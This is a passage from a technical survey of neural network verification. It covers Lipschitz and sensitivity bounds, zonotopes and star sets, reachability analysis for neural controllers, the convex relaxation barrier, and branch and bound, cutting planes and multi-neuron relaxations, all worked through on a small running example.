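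If a function has Lipschitz constant L on the ball, its value changes by at most L times the size of the input change. The value at the center and L therefore give lower and upper bounds on the function across the ball. A local constant only has to hold on the ball, so it can be smaller than a global one, which holds for all inputs.

In the running example, y1 and y2 each have a local l-infinity Lipschitz constant of 2. With a clean output of (1, 0) and ε = 1, this gives the box [−1, 3] × [−2, 2], with area 16. The box's upper bound on y1 is exact, unlike the dual's, but its lower bound is too low by 2. The margin has a constant of 4, so the guaranteed margin is 1 − 4 = −3. No smaller constant is valid, because the margin does change that fast in some directions. The guarantee is still loose because the margin never falls below its clean value, and a Lipschitz constant bounds only the size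 of a change, not its sign.

Bounds on the individual derivatives keep this information. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) add steps to the network's calculation that compute the derivatives by the chain rule. The verifier then bounds the derivatives in the same way as ordinary outputs. In the running example, the derivative of the margin lies in [0, 2] for x1 and in [−2, 0] for x2. The margin therefore never falls as x1 grows and never rises as x2 grows, so its minimum is at (−1, 1). Evaluating the network there gives the exact minimum, 1.

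Tighter Lipschitz bounds can take longer to compute but can also reduce total verification time. Sharifi and Fazlyab tested several bounds in a verifier for networks with the smooth activation function tanh. The tightest, LipSDP, solves a convex optimization problem with matrix constraints, while their own LipLT variant uses only matrix products and norms. On a small control problem, verification took 1.36 seconds with LipSDP and 0.53 seconds with LipLT. On a harder quadrotor drone problem, LipSDP took 7.4 seconds to compute its constants but reduced the total time from 375 to 181 seconds, because the verifier split the input region into fewer pieces.

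### Maximum sensitivity

Xiang and colleagues use the word sensitivity for a different quantity. Their "maximum sensitivity" is the largest change in any output when the input changes by at most δ in the l-infinity norm. In the running example with δ = 1, its exact value is 2, because both y1 and y2 can move by up to 2 from their clean values. Multiplying the outputs by s multiplies this measure by s instead of sᵐ, and a small change in one output does not lower the measure when another output changes a lot.

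Their algorithm computes an upper bound on this quantity by carrying a single radius from layer to layer. In the running example, the hidden outputs can change by up to 2, so the algorithm lets both vary from −2 to 2, although a ReLU never gives a negative output. It therefore bounds the change in each of y1 and y2 by 4, twice the true value. The resulting box has an area of 64, four times that of the interval box. But the method works for any activation function that never decreases, including tanh and the sigmoid.

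Xiang and colleagues reduce the error by covering the input region with small cubes. They run the network at the center of each cube, compute a box around that output and take the union of the boxes. The union can follow the shape of a reachable set that no single box fits well.

One test of the method used a network that predicts the position of a two-jointed robot arm. The network was trained only on data from the arm's normal working range, but the safety requirement covered a wider range of joint angles. With cubes of radius 0.05, the result was inconclusive, even though 5,000 random simulations produced no unsafe output. With a radius of 0.02, the method proved that the network was safe. The number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this approach is practical only for networks with few inputs.

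### Output sets other than boxes

Adding dual bounds in more directions can also improve the fit to the reachable set. Any vector c gives a guaranteed inequality c·y ≥ J(c), and several of these inequalities define a polytope around the reachable set. The box uses only the directions ±eᵢ. In the running example with α = 0, the box has area 12. Bounding y1 − y2 and y1 + y2 from below, with two more evaluations, cuts off two corners and reduces the area to 8. Bounding them from above as well reduces it to 7. These eight inequalities describe exactly the set of outputs that the triangle relaxation allows, so further directions cannot help. With exact bounds instead of dual bounds, the same directions would recover the reachable set, which has area 4.

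Comparing every ordered pair of outputs in a ten-output network takes 90 bounds, while a box takes 20. Sharifi and Fazlyab bounded the outputs of two-output networks in 16 evenly spaced directions. The resulting sets were tight, but computing them on a tanh network with three hidden layers took 47.5 seconds, compared with 0.003 seconds for a zonotope.

A zonotope keeps some of the dependence between outputs by writing them in terms of shared variables. In the running example, each hidden output lies between the parallel lines z/2 and z/2 + 1. It therefore equals z/2 + 1/2 + t/2 for some t between −1 and 1. Substituting this for both neurons gives

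y1 = 2 + x1 + (t1 + t2)/2 and y2 = x2 + (t1 − t2)/2.

As the four variables range over [−1, 1], the outputs fill an octagon with area 14. The smallest box around it is the dual box for α = 1/2, with area 16. Because t1 and t2 appear in both outputs, part of the uncertainty cancels when one output is subtracted from the other, so the smallest margin is −1 over the octagon but −2 over the box. No zonotope can match the triangular reachable set exactly, because every zonotope is symmetric about its center and a triangle is not.

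Star sets don't have this restriction. A star set also describes the outputs as a linear function of shared variables, but any list of linear inequalities can constrain those variables. With the inequalities of the triangle relaxation, the star set for the running example is the five-sided set of area 7. Finding the smallest or largest output in a star set generally requires solving a linear program, whereas for a zonotope it takes only a sum of absolute values. An exact version splits the set in two at each unstable neuron and can produce exponentially many pieces.

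### Output sets for neural controllers

In a control system, a network receives the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and outputs an action. The action changes the state, which becomes the network's next input. To prove that the machine stays safe, a verifier has to follow all possible states through many such steps. In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang and Johnson (2018) alternate between enclosing the network's possible actions and using a model of the machine to enclose the states that those actions can produce. Early methods for such loops often had large over-approximation errors, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026).

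Such errors can grow with each step. Suppose the state is a single number x between −1 and 1, the action is u = max(0, −x) − max(0, x), and the next state is x + u. Since u always equals −x, the next state is 0. But the exact range of u is [−1, 1], and adding this to the range of x gives [−2, 2]. The enclosure doubles in width at every step because it allows x and u to have the same sign.

Bounding the whole step at once prevents this. With parallel lines around each ReLU, u lies between −x − 1/2 and −x + 1/2. Adding x puts the next state between −1/2 and 1/2, so the enclosure halves at every step. After ten steps, the first method gives [−1024, 1024] and the second gives roughly [−0.001, 0.001].

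Li and colleagues use α,β-CROWN in this way, passing it the controller and the machine's equations as one function. The verifier encloses the function's outputs in a box, which becomes the input region for the next step. Replacing the reachable set with a box at each step can still lose information about how the state variables depend on one another. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that repeated boxes can become coarse and describes symbolic reachability analysis, an alternative that encodes several time steps in one problem.

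A proof's success can depend on how tight the bounds are. Sharifi and Fazlyab proved that a neural controller guides a simplified quadrotor model past two spherical obstacles over ten time steps. An earlier method based only on Lipschitz constants ran out of its allotted memory on the same problem.

A single convex set can fail to prove safety even if it is as tight as possible. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that passes above or below an obstacle depending on where it starts. Any convex set that contains both routes also covers the space between them, including the obstacle. The paper's method works backward from the obstacle, enclosing all the states from which the controller would steer the robot into it. If no possible starting state is in that enclosure, the robot is safe.

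For machines governed by linear equations, Rober and colleagues first find the states from which some permitted action would lead to the obstacle. They then compute linear bounds on the network over that region and keep only the states from which an action within those bounds still leads there. This avoids running the network backward, which would be impractical because a ReLU output of zero could come from any negative pre-activation.

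Hybrid zonotopes can represent separate routes without filling the space between them, because some of their shared variables take only two values. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses them to compute exact reachable sets for controllers with internal memory. The description grows with the total number of unstable ReLUs over all time steps. To limit this growth, the method can cap the number of two-valued variables and use the triangle relaxation for the remaining neurons.

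## How loose the bounds are and why

In the running example, the linear program gives an upper bound of 4 on y1, but the network never outputs more than 3. Gaps like this can make a proof fail even when the network is robust. Their size depends on the network, the radius and how the verifier computes the bounds.

### Where the looseness comes from

Relaxing neurons one at a time loses information even if each relaxation is as tight as possible. The lines around each ReLU must hold over that neuron's whole range, so together they must hold for every combination of pre-activations in a box. Chiu and colleagues call the error from enlarging the set of pre-activations to this box geometric loss, and the error from using poor lines over the box functional loss. They argue that α-CROWN has only geometric loss, because the best slopes give the exact minimum over the box of any linear function of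 a layer's outputs.

In the running example, the upper lines give h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2, which is at most 4 on the box. The lines are exact at the corner (2, 2), where h1 + h2 equals 4. The bound has to be this high only because the box includes that corner, which lies outside the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2 that the network can reach.

In deeper networks the errors compound, because the bounds on one layer determine the triangles in the next. Suppose y1 feeds another neuron, max(0, y1 − 3). Since y1 never exceeds 3, this neuron always outputs zero. But the linear program allows y1 to reach 4, so the computed range of the new pre-activation is [−2, 1]. The neuron is therefore treated as unstable, and the upper bound on its output is 1. Salman and colleagues warn that this effect can be a problem for very deep networks and for recurrent ones.

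The verifier can add error by stopping at a suboptimal dual point. Better slopes can remove this error, but not the error from the box.

### How the gap depends on the radius and the training

On the random networks that Wong and Kolter plotted, the relaxation was close to exact at ε = 0.05 but much too loose at 0.25. Training a network on the dual bounds can keep them tight at larger radii. Wong and Kolter trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons to recognize human activities from sensor data, using a different radius each time. They then attacked each network by moving every input coordinate a distance ε in the direction that increases the loss. The true worst-case error lies between the error under attack and the dual bound:

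| Radius | Error under attack | Dual bound on the error | Difference in percentage points | Error without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.20% | 22.80% | 0.60 | 9.20% |
| 0.1 | 36.62% | 37.09% | 0.47 | 15.74% |
| 0.25 | 64.24% | 64.47% | 0.23 | 47.66% |
| 0.5 | 67.32% | 67.86% | 0.54 | 47.08% |
| 1 | 81.80% | 81.80% | 0 | 81.80% |

The bound is never off by more than 0.6 percentage points, but a tight bound doesn't make a network useful. At radius 1 the three errors are equal, as they would be if the network gave the same answer for every input. The network also has only one hidden layer, so errors from the relaxation have little chance to compound.

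The bounds were much looser on normally trained networks. For a normally trained classifier of the same activities at radius 0.05, the dual bound on the error was 81.56%, while a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), reached an error of 63.82%. PGD takes many small steps that increase the loss and moves the input back into the ball whenever it leaves. For normally trained classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing and house numbers, the bound was 100%, so it certified no images, although PGD failed on about 17% to 18% of the test images in each case.

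These comparisons combine all the sources of error. To isolate the error from the dual point, Wong and Kolter also solved the linear program exactly and compared its optimum with their dual bound. The two nearly matched on a digit classifier trained with their method, but not on a random network or a normally trained one. One likely reason is that their training improves the bound at the fixed slopes, so it favors weights for which those slopes work well. Both numbers come from the relaxed program, so even when they nearly match, the bound may still be far from the true value.

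### The convex relaxation barrier

By strong duality, the linear program's own dual can only match its optimum. Theorem 4.2 in the paper by Salman and colleagues shows that switching to the Lagrangian dual of the original problem, which keeps the exact activation functions, does no better than the tightest convex relaxation of each layer. Corollary 4.3 states that the two give the same value for ReLU and several other activation functions, including sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling over non-overlapping windows.

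The running example shows why keeping the exact ReLU doesn't help. To bound the largest y1, attach the same multiplier ρ to both equations, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and let z1 and z2 vary independently over [−2, 2]. The quantity to maximize becomes

1 + (h1 − ρ·z1) + (h2 − ρ·z2) + 2ρ·x1.

For ρ between 0 and 1/2, each bracket is largest at z = 2, where it equals 2 − 2ρ, and the total is 5 − 2ρ. For larger ρ, each bracket is largest at z = −2, where it equals 2ρ, and the total is 1 + 6ρ. The best choice is ρ = 1/2, which gives 4, the same bound as the triangle relaxation. Using different multipliers for the two equations doesn't improve it. At ρ = 1/2, each bracket equals |z|/2, which is largest at both ends of the range. The bound allows both neurons to be at an end at once, but the network doesn't.

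Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly, interval bounds and the method of Wong and Kolter, all of which use the same relaxation or a looser one. Exact solvers, branch and bound, and relaxations that treat several neurons jointly can give tighter bounds than this limit allows.

### Solving the relaxation exactly

How much this barrier matters depends on how close the fast methods already come to it and how far it is from the true value. To measure both distances, Salman and colleagues solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for each bound, and then one for each rival class. The experiment took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. They compared the results with Wong and Kolter's fast dual bound, with PGD, and with the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues, run for up to an hour on each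 problem.

The table gives results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure is the percentage of test images that the network misclassifies or that an attacker could make it misclassify. PGD gives a lower bound on this percentage, and the last two columns give upper bounds. Where the exact solver ran out of time, its column shows the range it established.

| Training | Radius | PGD attack | Exact solver | Linear programs solved exactly | Quick dual bound |
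|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Normal | 0.05 | 53.37 | 53.37 to 94.04 | 97.95 | 99.39 |
| On PGD attacks | 0.03 | 4.17 | 4.18 to 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| On the dual bound | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| On the dual bound | 0.4 | 81.85 | 83.17 | 83.62 | 87.89 |

For the network trained on PGD attacks at radius 0.1, solving the programs exactly lowers the upper bound from 71.34% to 61.59%, which closes less than a fifth of the gap to the attack's 15.86%. Of the remaining gap of about 46 percentage points, at least 27 come from the relaxation, because the exact solver proved that the true figure is at most 34.37%. The other 19 could come from the relaxation or from attacks that PGD missed.

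Solving the linear program exactly certifies almost 10% more of the test images in this case, and almost 9% more for the normally trained network at radius 0.02. But most of the gap remains, and a faster solver for the same linear program would not close it for these networks.

The relaxation is close to exact for the networks trained on the dual bound, so the results don't show that it is loose for every network. The table also covers only small networks, because exact answers are much harder to get for large ones.

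Salman and colleagues also compared the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded with the largest radius that the linear programs could certify, using ten images from each of two data sets. The ratio of the first to the second was 1.5 to 5 for digit classifiers with normal or PGD training, and below 1.5 for those trained on the dual bound. For classifiers of small color photographs, it was between 1.5 and 2, whatever the training. Networks with random weights gave similar results.

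### Larger networks and l-2 balls

For l-2 balls, the gap can be enormous. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, tested a classifier of color photographs with about 65,000 neurons:

| Method | Images verified |
|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% |
| β-CROWN (adds branch and bound) | 5.0% |
| BICCOS (also adds cutting planes) | 6.0% |
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 47.5% |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% |

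The first three methods took up to 289 seconds per image, SDP-CROWN took 73, and the Lipschitz bound took almost no time. All of these methods are sound, so at least 61% of the images were robust even though α-CROWN couldn't prove it.

The bounds are loose because each ReLU is relaxed over the range of its own pre-activation, even when the pre-activations cannot all reach the ends of their ranges together. Take a layer of n neurons whose pre-activations fill an l-2 ball of radius 1 around zero, and suppose the output is the sum of the n ReLUs. The true maximum is √n, which occurs when all the pre-activations equal 1/√n. Each pre-activation z can range over [−1, 1] on its own, so the triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU's output h by h ≤ (z + 1)/2. The pre-activations sum to at most √n, so adding these inequalities gives an upper bound of (n + √n)/2. With 10,000 neurons, the true maximum is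 100 and the bound is 5,050. If the pre-activations fill an l-infinity ball of radius 1 instead, the bound is exact, since both numbers are 10,000.

The good result for the Lipschitz bound depends on how the network was trained. According to the 2026 paper by Chiu and colleagues, SDP-CROWN works well on networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, where even a simple product of norms is informative. On five image classifiers trained without this constraint, their newer method verified 17 to 57.5 percentage points more images than the best earlier methods.

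Other recent work suggests that convexity itself is not always what makes bounds loose. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) compared relaxations with exact mixed-integer answers on 100 ReLU networks. The standard semidefinite relaxation, a convex program with matrix constraints, left significant gaps. A tighter convex program, which also requires every entry of the matrix to be nonnegative, matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. With a general-purpose solver, the computation this program needs grows quickly with network size, so linear relaxations with branch and bound remain the usual choice.

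### Functions that the triangle cannot bound exactly

Different ReLU networks can compute the same function, and the bounds may be tight for one and loose for another. The bounds also depend on the relaxation. The network max(0, x) + max(0, −x) computes |x|, which has a maximum of 1 on [−1, 1]. Interval bounds give a maximum of 2, while the triangle relaxation gives exactly 1 because its upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1.

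This raises the question of which functions have some network that a given relaxation can bound exactly. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, study this for continuous piecewise linear functions, the functions that ReLU networks compute. They call the analysis of a network precise if its lower and upper bounds are exact on every input box. For functions of one variable, they report:

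| Function | Interval bounds | One lower line with α = 0 | Triangle | Whole layer relaxed jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Convex | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Any piecewise linear | no | open | open | yes |

A "no" means that some functions in the class have no precise network. The triangle is also exact for more networks than a single lower line is. A convex function with n linear pieces has n − 1 bends, and a network can produce each bend with a ReLU that is active either to the left or to the right of the bend. The triangle is exact for all 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of these choices, whereas the relaxation with α = 0 is exact for only one.

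With two variables, even the triangle fails on a very simple function, the larger of two numbers. One network for it is

max(x, y) = y + max(0, x − y).

The network y + ReLU(x − y) computes max(x, y) exactly. On the unit square, x − y ranges over [−1, 1], so the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2. This bound reaches 3/2 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that every finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has a loose triangle bound on at least one box.

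Their proof considers a small square around a point where x = y. A finite network has only finitely many linear regions, so they can choose the point and the square so that every neuron either is stable there or switches on the line x = y. Because the unstable neurons all switch on the same line, they can merge these neurons, layer by layer, into a single ReLU plus a linear function without making the triangle bounds looser. The only such formula that equals max(x, y) is y + max(0, x − y). On a square with sides of length s, the triangle bound overestimates the formula's maximum by s/2. The original network's bounds are no tighter, so they can't be exact either.

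The argument also applies to y1 in the running example. Near the input (0.5, 0.5), the first hidden neuron is always on and y1 equals 1 + x1 + x2 + max(0, x1 − x2). If each input can change by up to 0.1, the true maximum over the resulting square is 2.2, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 2.3. Rewriting the network cannot make the bound exact on every such square.

The theorem rules out exact bounds but not close ones. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that any continuous function on a bounded region has a ReLU network whose interval bounds are correct to within any chosen tolerance. The two results are compatible because the error in the theorem's proof gets smaller as the square used in the proof gets smaller. Neither result shows whether training will find a network with tight bounds, or how large that network would have to be.

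### Relaxing a whole layer at once

The triangle relaxation gives a loose upper bound on max(x, y) because it relates the ReLU's output only to the difference x − y. On the unit square, max(0, x − y) is also at most 1 − y, and adding this inequality gives the exact upper bound of 1. Relaxing the whole layer jointly gives exact bounds for any network with one hidden layer. This works because the network's output is a linear function of the hidden layer's outputs, and a linear function has the same minimum and maximum over a set as over its convex hull.

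With two hidden layers, this argument breaks down. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example with inputs in the square [−1, 1]². The first hidden layer computes

u1 = max(0, −x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5) and u2 = max(0, −x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), but u1 + u2 never exceeds 1 when both values are positive. The true minimum of the output is therefore 1. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time has no way to exclude this point, so its lower bound is at most 0. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the error to at least 1,000.

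Relaxing several layers together fixes this example but not the general problem. Mao and colleagues separate the two parts of the network with layers that pass their values on unchanged. With enough of these layers, no group that the relaxation treats jointly contains both parts. They prove that the error can be arbitrarily large for any relaxation that covers only a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, even 99%. All their proofs have been formalized in Lean, a computer proof checker.

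They also prove that for any network and any fixed input polytope, there is an equivalent network whose output the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. The construction adds ReLUs at the end that clip the output to its true range, so it requires knowing that range in advance.

Mao and colleagues present this as something single-neuron relaxations cannot do, but the comparison uses two different standards. Baader and colleagues require one network to have exact bounds on every box, while the clipping construction needs exact bounds only on one input set. By that weaker standard, clipping works for the triangle too. On the unit square, max(x, y) equals

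1 − max(0, 1 − y − max(0, x − y)),

and both the triangle and interval bounds give this network the exact range [0, 1]. On a small square around (0.5, 0.5), the clipping has no effect and the triangle's error returns. The function max(x, y) still separates the two kinds of relaxation by the stricter standard, since joint relaxation of y + max(0, x − y) is exact on every box.

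## Tightening the bounds beyond the triangle

In the running example, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 4 on y1 because it allows the two hidden neurons to take a pair of values that no single input produces. Better slopes can't lower this bound, since 4 is the optimum of the linear program. A tighter bound requires information that the triangles leave out. A verifier can split the problem into cases, add inequalities that relate several neurons, or relax each neuron over its separate inputs instead of over their sum.

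### From 4 to 3 in the running example

On the half of the input square where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the first neuron is on, so h1 = z1 exactly. The second keeps its upper line, h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1, and therefore

y1 ≤ z1 + z2/2 + 2 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 2.

This bound still reaches 4, at (1, 1). On the other half, h1 = 0, so y1 ≤ z2/2 + 2, which is at most 3. The bound for the whole square is the larger of the two, so the first split does not tighten it. Splitting the first half again, by the sign of x1 − x2, removes the last triangle. Then y1 equals 2·x1 + 1 where both neurons are on and x1 + x2 + 1 where only the first is on, and neither expression exceeds 3.

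Adding the inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2 achieves the same result without any split. When both neurons are on, h1 + h2 = z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. When only one is on, the sum is that neuron's output, which is also at most 2. The inequality therefore holds for every allowed input, and it gives y1 ≤ 3.

Relaxing each neuron over its inputs also gives 3. Over the square, h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) equals 2 at the corner (1, 1) and 0 at the other three corners. The tightest concave upper bound is h1 ≤ 1 + min(x1, x2), and for the second neuron it is h2 ≤ 1 + min(x1, −x2). These imply h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2, which add up to h1 + h2 ≤ 2 again. The triangle's upper line for the first neuron, (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, is the average of 1 + x1 and 1 + x2, so it is never lower than 1 + min(x1, x2).

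### Branch and bound

Branch and bound automates the splitting. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the whole input region. It takes a subproblem off the list and bounds it. If the bound proves the property there, the verifier moves on to the next subproblem. If not, it looks for a real violation. If it finds none, it picks an unstable neuron and adds two subproblems to the list, one with the neuron on and one with it off. If the list becomes empty, the property holds over the whole input region.

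With n unstable neurons, the search can still grow to 2ⁿ subproblems. Its speed in practice depends on how early the verifier can use the bounds to drop a branch and how many branches it can bound per second. Some verifiers split the input region instead of splitting on neurons, which works well for networks with few inputs but scales badly to images.

Each split adds a constraint, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, and ignoring it can make the bound much looser. For example, on the branch where both neurons are on, y1 = 1 + 2·x1, which has a minimum of −1 over the full square, at x1 = −1. But both neurons can be on only if x1 ≥ 0, so the true minimum on this branch is 1.

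A linear-programming solver can include the split constraints directly, but it is slow. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, instead give each one a multiplier β ≥ 0 and keep the bound-propagation method. On this branch z1 and z2 are never negative, so subtracting multiples of them can only lower the right-hand side:

y1 ≥ 1 + 2·x1 − β₁z1 − β₂z2.

With β₁ = β₂ = 1, everything except the constant cancels and the bound is exactly 1. In the dual network, a neuron split to be on passes back ν̂ + β instead of ν̂, and one split to be off passes back −β instead of 0. By weak duality, every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust β by gradient steps along with the slopes α. If no input satisfies a branch's splits, the bound can be raised without limit, and the verifier can discard the branch once the bound is high enough.

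Branch and bound with β-CROWN ran up to a thousand times faster than versions based on linear programming. Its bounds were also generally better than those of typical linear-programming verifiers, even though it only approximates a dual optimum. This is because β-CROWN can also optimize the hidden-layer bounds l and u, which are normally fixed in a linear program.

### Choosing the neuron to split

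Splitting the wrong neuron doubles the work but barely tightens the bound. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, argue that common rules for choosing a neuron go wrong because they favor neurons with wide ranges or large average effects. In their example, neuron A ranges over [−2, 18] and neuron B over [−4, 4], with equal output weights. Suppose the failed bound is worst at an input where A's pre-activation is 8 and B's is 0. The upper line exceeds the ReLU by 1 at A and by 2 at B, so B causes more of the error there even though its range is less than half as wide.

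Their method starts from the input at which the linear bound is worst. Finding it takes almost no extra work, because the signs of a linear function's coefficients determine the corner of a box where the function is smallest. If the real network violates the property at that input, the search ends. Otherwise, the method scores each unstable neuron by its gap at that input and by how strongly the neuron affects the bound.

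Suppose the goal in the running example is to prove y1 ≤ 3.5. The first bound is y1 ≤ x1 + 3, and the rule picks the corner (1, −1), where the network outputs 3. At that corner, z1 = 0, where the upper line is 1 above the ReLU, and z2 = 2, where the upper line is exact, so the method splits the first neuron. On the half where that neuron is active, the bound is worst at (1, 1), where z2 = 0, so the method splits the second neuron next. In tests on image classifiers, the rule produced smaller search trees and shorter running times than established rules.

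### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality, such as h1 + h2 ≤ 2, that the real network always satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. Solvers for mixed-integer programs have long generated cuts automatically. Bound propagation couldn't use general cuts until *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN.

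A cut enters the bound through a multiplier, just as a split constraint does. Since 2 − h1 − h2 is never negative, for any γ ≥ 0

y1 ≤ 1 + h1 + h2 + γ(2 − h1 − h2) = 1 + 2γ + (1 − γ)(h1 + h2).

The triangles' upper lines give h1 + h2 ≤ 3, so the bound is 4 − γ for γ between 0 and 1. It reaches 3 at γ = 1 and loosens for larger γ. The bound is sound for every γ as long as the cut is valid. GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, which becomes a bottleneck when the network is too large for it.

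BICCOS, which Zhou, Brix and colleagues published in 2024, infers cuts from branch and bound itself. Suppose again that the goal is y1 ≤ 3.5, and that the verifier has already shown y1 ≤ 3 on the branch with both neurons on. Any violation must then have at least one neuron off, so the binary variables of the mixed-integer encoding must satisfy a1 + a2 ≤ 1. The encoding also has h1 ≤ 2·a1 and h2 ≤ 2·a2, so h1 + h2 ≤ 2 and y1 ≤ 3 for any remaining candidate. This is below 3.5, so the property is proved after solving only one branch. Such a cut only has to hold for inputs that could still violate the property, not for every input.

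The verifier NeuralSAT uses a similar idea from solvers for logical formulas, which record each combination of choices that led to a contradiction and never try it again.

### Clipping the input region

A bound that fails to prove a property can still show where a violation would have to be. In the running example, y1 ≤ x1 + 3 fails to prove y1 ≤ 3.5, but it does prove it wherever x1 ≤ 0.5. Only the strip with x1 between 0.5 and 1 remains. On that strip, both pre-activations range over [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2], and the upper lines drop to h ≤ 0.8z + 0.4. The new bound is

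y1 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 1.8 ≤ 3.4,

which proves the property without splitting a single neuron.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) builds this step into branch and bound. Its first algorithm shrinks the input region in this way, using linear constraints that bound propagation has already produced. The region does not shrink when a constraint cuts diagonally across it. For example, the smallest box around the half of the square with x1 + x2 ≤ 0 is the whole square. The second algorithm therefore applies the constraints directly to the hidden-layer bounds. If the network had a third neuron with pre-activation x1 + 2·x2, its upper bound over the square would be 3. Writing the pre-activation as (x1 + x2) + x2 shows that it is at most 1 on this half.

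Both algorithms run on graphics processors without an external solver. The α,β-CROWN team added them for the 2025 verification competition. The team reports that clipping cut the problem size and total running time by more than half on a task about the stability of neural controllers, in a description reproduced in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

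### Constraints on groups of neurons

With a multi-neuron relaxation, a verifier finds joint inequalities systematically. It takes a small group of neurons, bounds some combinations of their pre-activations, and computes inequalities that hold in every on/off case. Separate ranges for z1 and z2 allow the point (2, 2), so they can't prove h1 + h2 ≤ 2. Adding the bound z1 + z2 ≤ 2 makes it provable.

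A group of k neurons has up to 2ᵏ cases, so the groups have to be small. PRIMA (Müller et al., 2022) covers a layer with many small, overlapping groups and approximates the convex hull for each. This still takes a lot of computation on a large network.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint inequalities for only a few neurons and keep single-neuron bounds for the rest. They choose those few using rules designed for branch and bound, which select neurons whose relaxation loosens the bound. These neurons are also good candidates for a tighter relaxation. The resulting bounds are never looser than the single-neuron bounds the method starts from. On fully connected digit classifiers, the method helped the verifier Marabou solve 49% more problems, with 17% less running time. The comparison is with an earlier version of Marabou,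 so it doesn't show how the method would perform against the fastest verifiers.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved that joint constraints also have limits, since even a relaxation that treats most of the layers together can have an arbitrarily large error on some networks. Branch and bound avoids this limit, but it can take exponential time.

### Relaxing a neuron over its inputs

The inequalities h1 ≤ 1 + x1 and h1 ≤ 1 + x2 belong to a general family that Anderson, Huchette and colleagues derived in their 2018 paper on mixed-integer formulations. Consider a neuron h = max(0, w·x + b) whose inputs range over a box. For each input, let Lᵢ be the end of its range that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest and Uᵢ the end that makes it largest. Then every subset I of the inputs gives a valid inequality:

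h ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − a)) over i in I, plus a·(b + Σ wᵢUᵢ over i not in I).

If I is empty, this is the familiar h ≤ u·a, and if I contains every input, it is h ≤ z − l(1 − a). The other subsets give new inequalities. For the first neuron of the running example, taking only the first input gives h1 ≤ x1 + (1 − a) + a = x1 + 1.

A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ of these inequalities, too many to write down for a real network. But a verifier needs only the ones its current solution violates, and it can find the most violated one quickly by putting each input i in the subset I if wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − a)) < a·wᵢUᵢ.

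The linear program maximizes y1 at x = (1, 0), where h1 = h2 = 1.5 and a = 0.75 for both neurons. For the first neuron, the comparison is 1.25 against 0.75 for x1 and 0.25 against 0.75 for x2, so the set I contains only x2. The resulting inequality is h1 ≤ 1 + x2. Its right side equals 1 at this solution, so h1 = 1.5 violates it. The same steps for the second neuron give h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding both inequalities to the program lowers the bound to 3.

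In 2020 Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed that, once a is eliminated, this family gives the tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron over a box of inputs. The convex relaxation barrier does not limit it, because that barrier applies to relaxations that use only the sum z. They used the relaxation in a linear program and in a fast propagation method. De Palma, Behl and colleagues then built two dual solvers that run on graphics processors. One keeps multipliers for a small, changing set of the inequalities, and the other uses sparse updates so that memory use grows only linearly.

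The relaxation still treats the neuron's inputs as independent. That is correct for the first layer over an l-infinity ball, but in later layers the inputs are outputs of neurons that depend on the same pixels.

### Semidefinite relaxations

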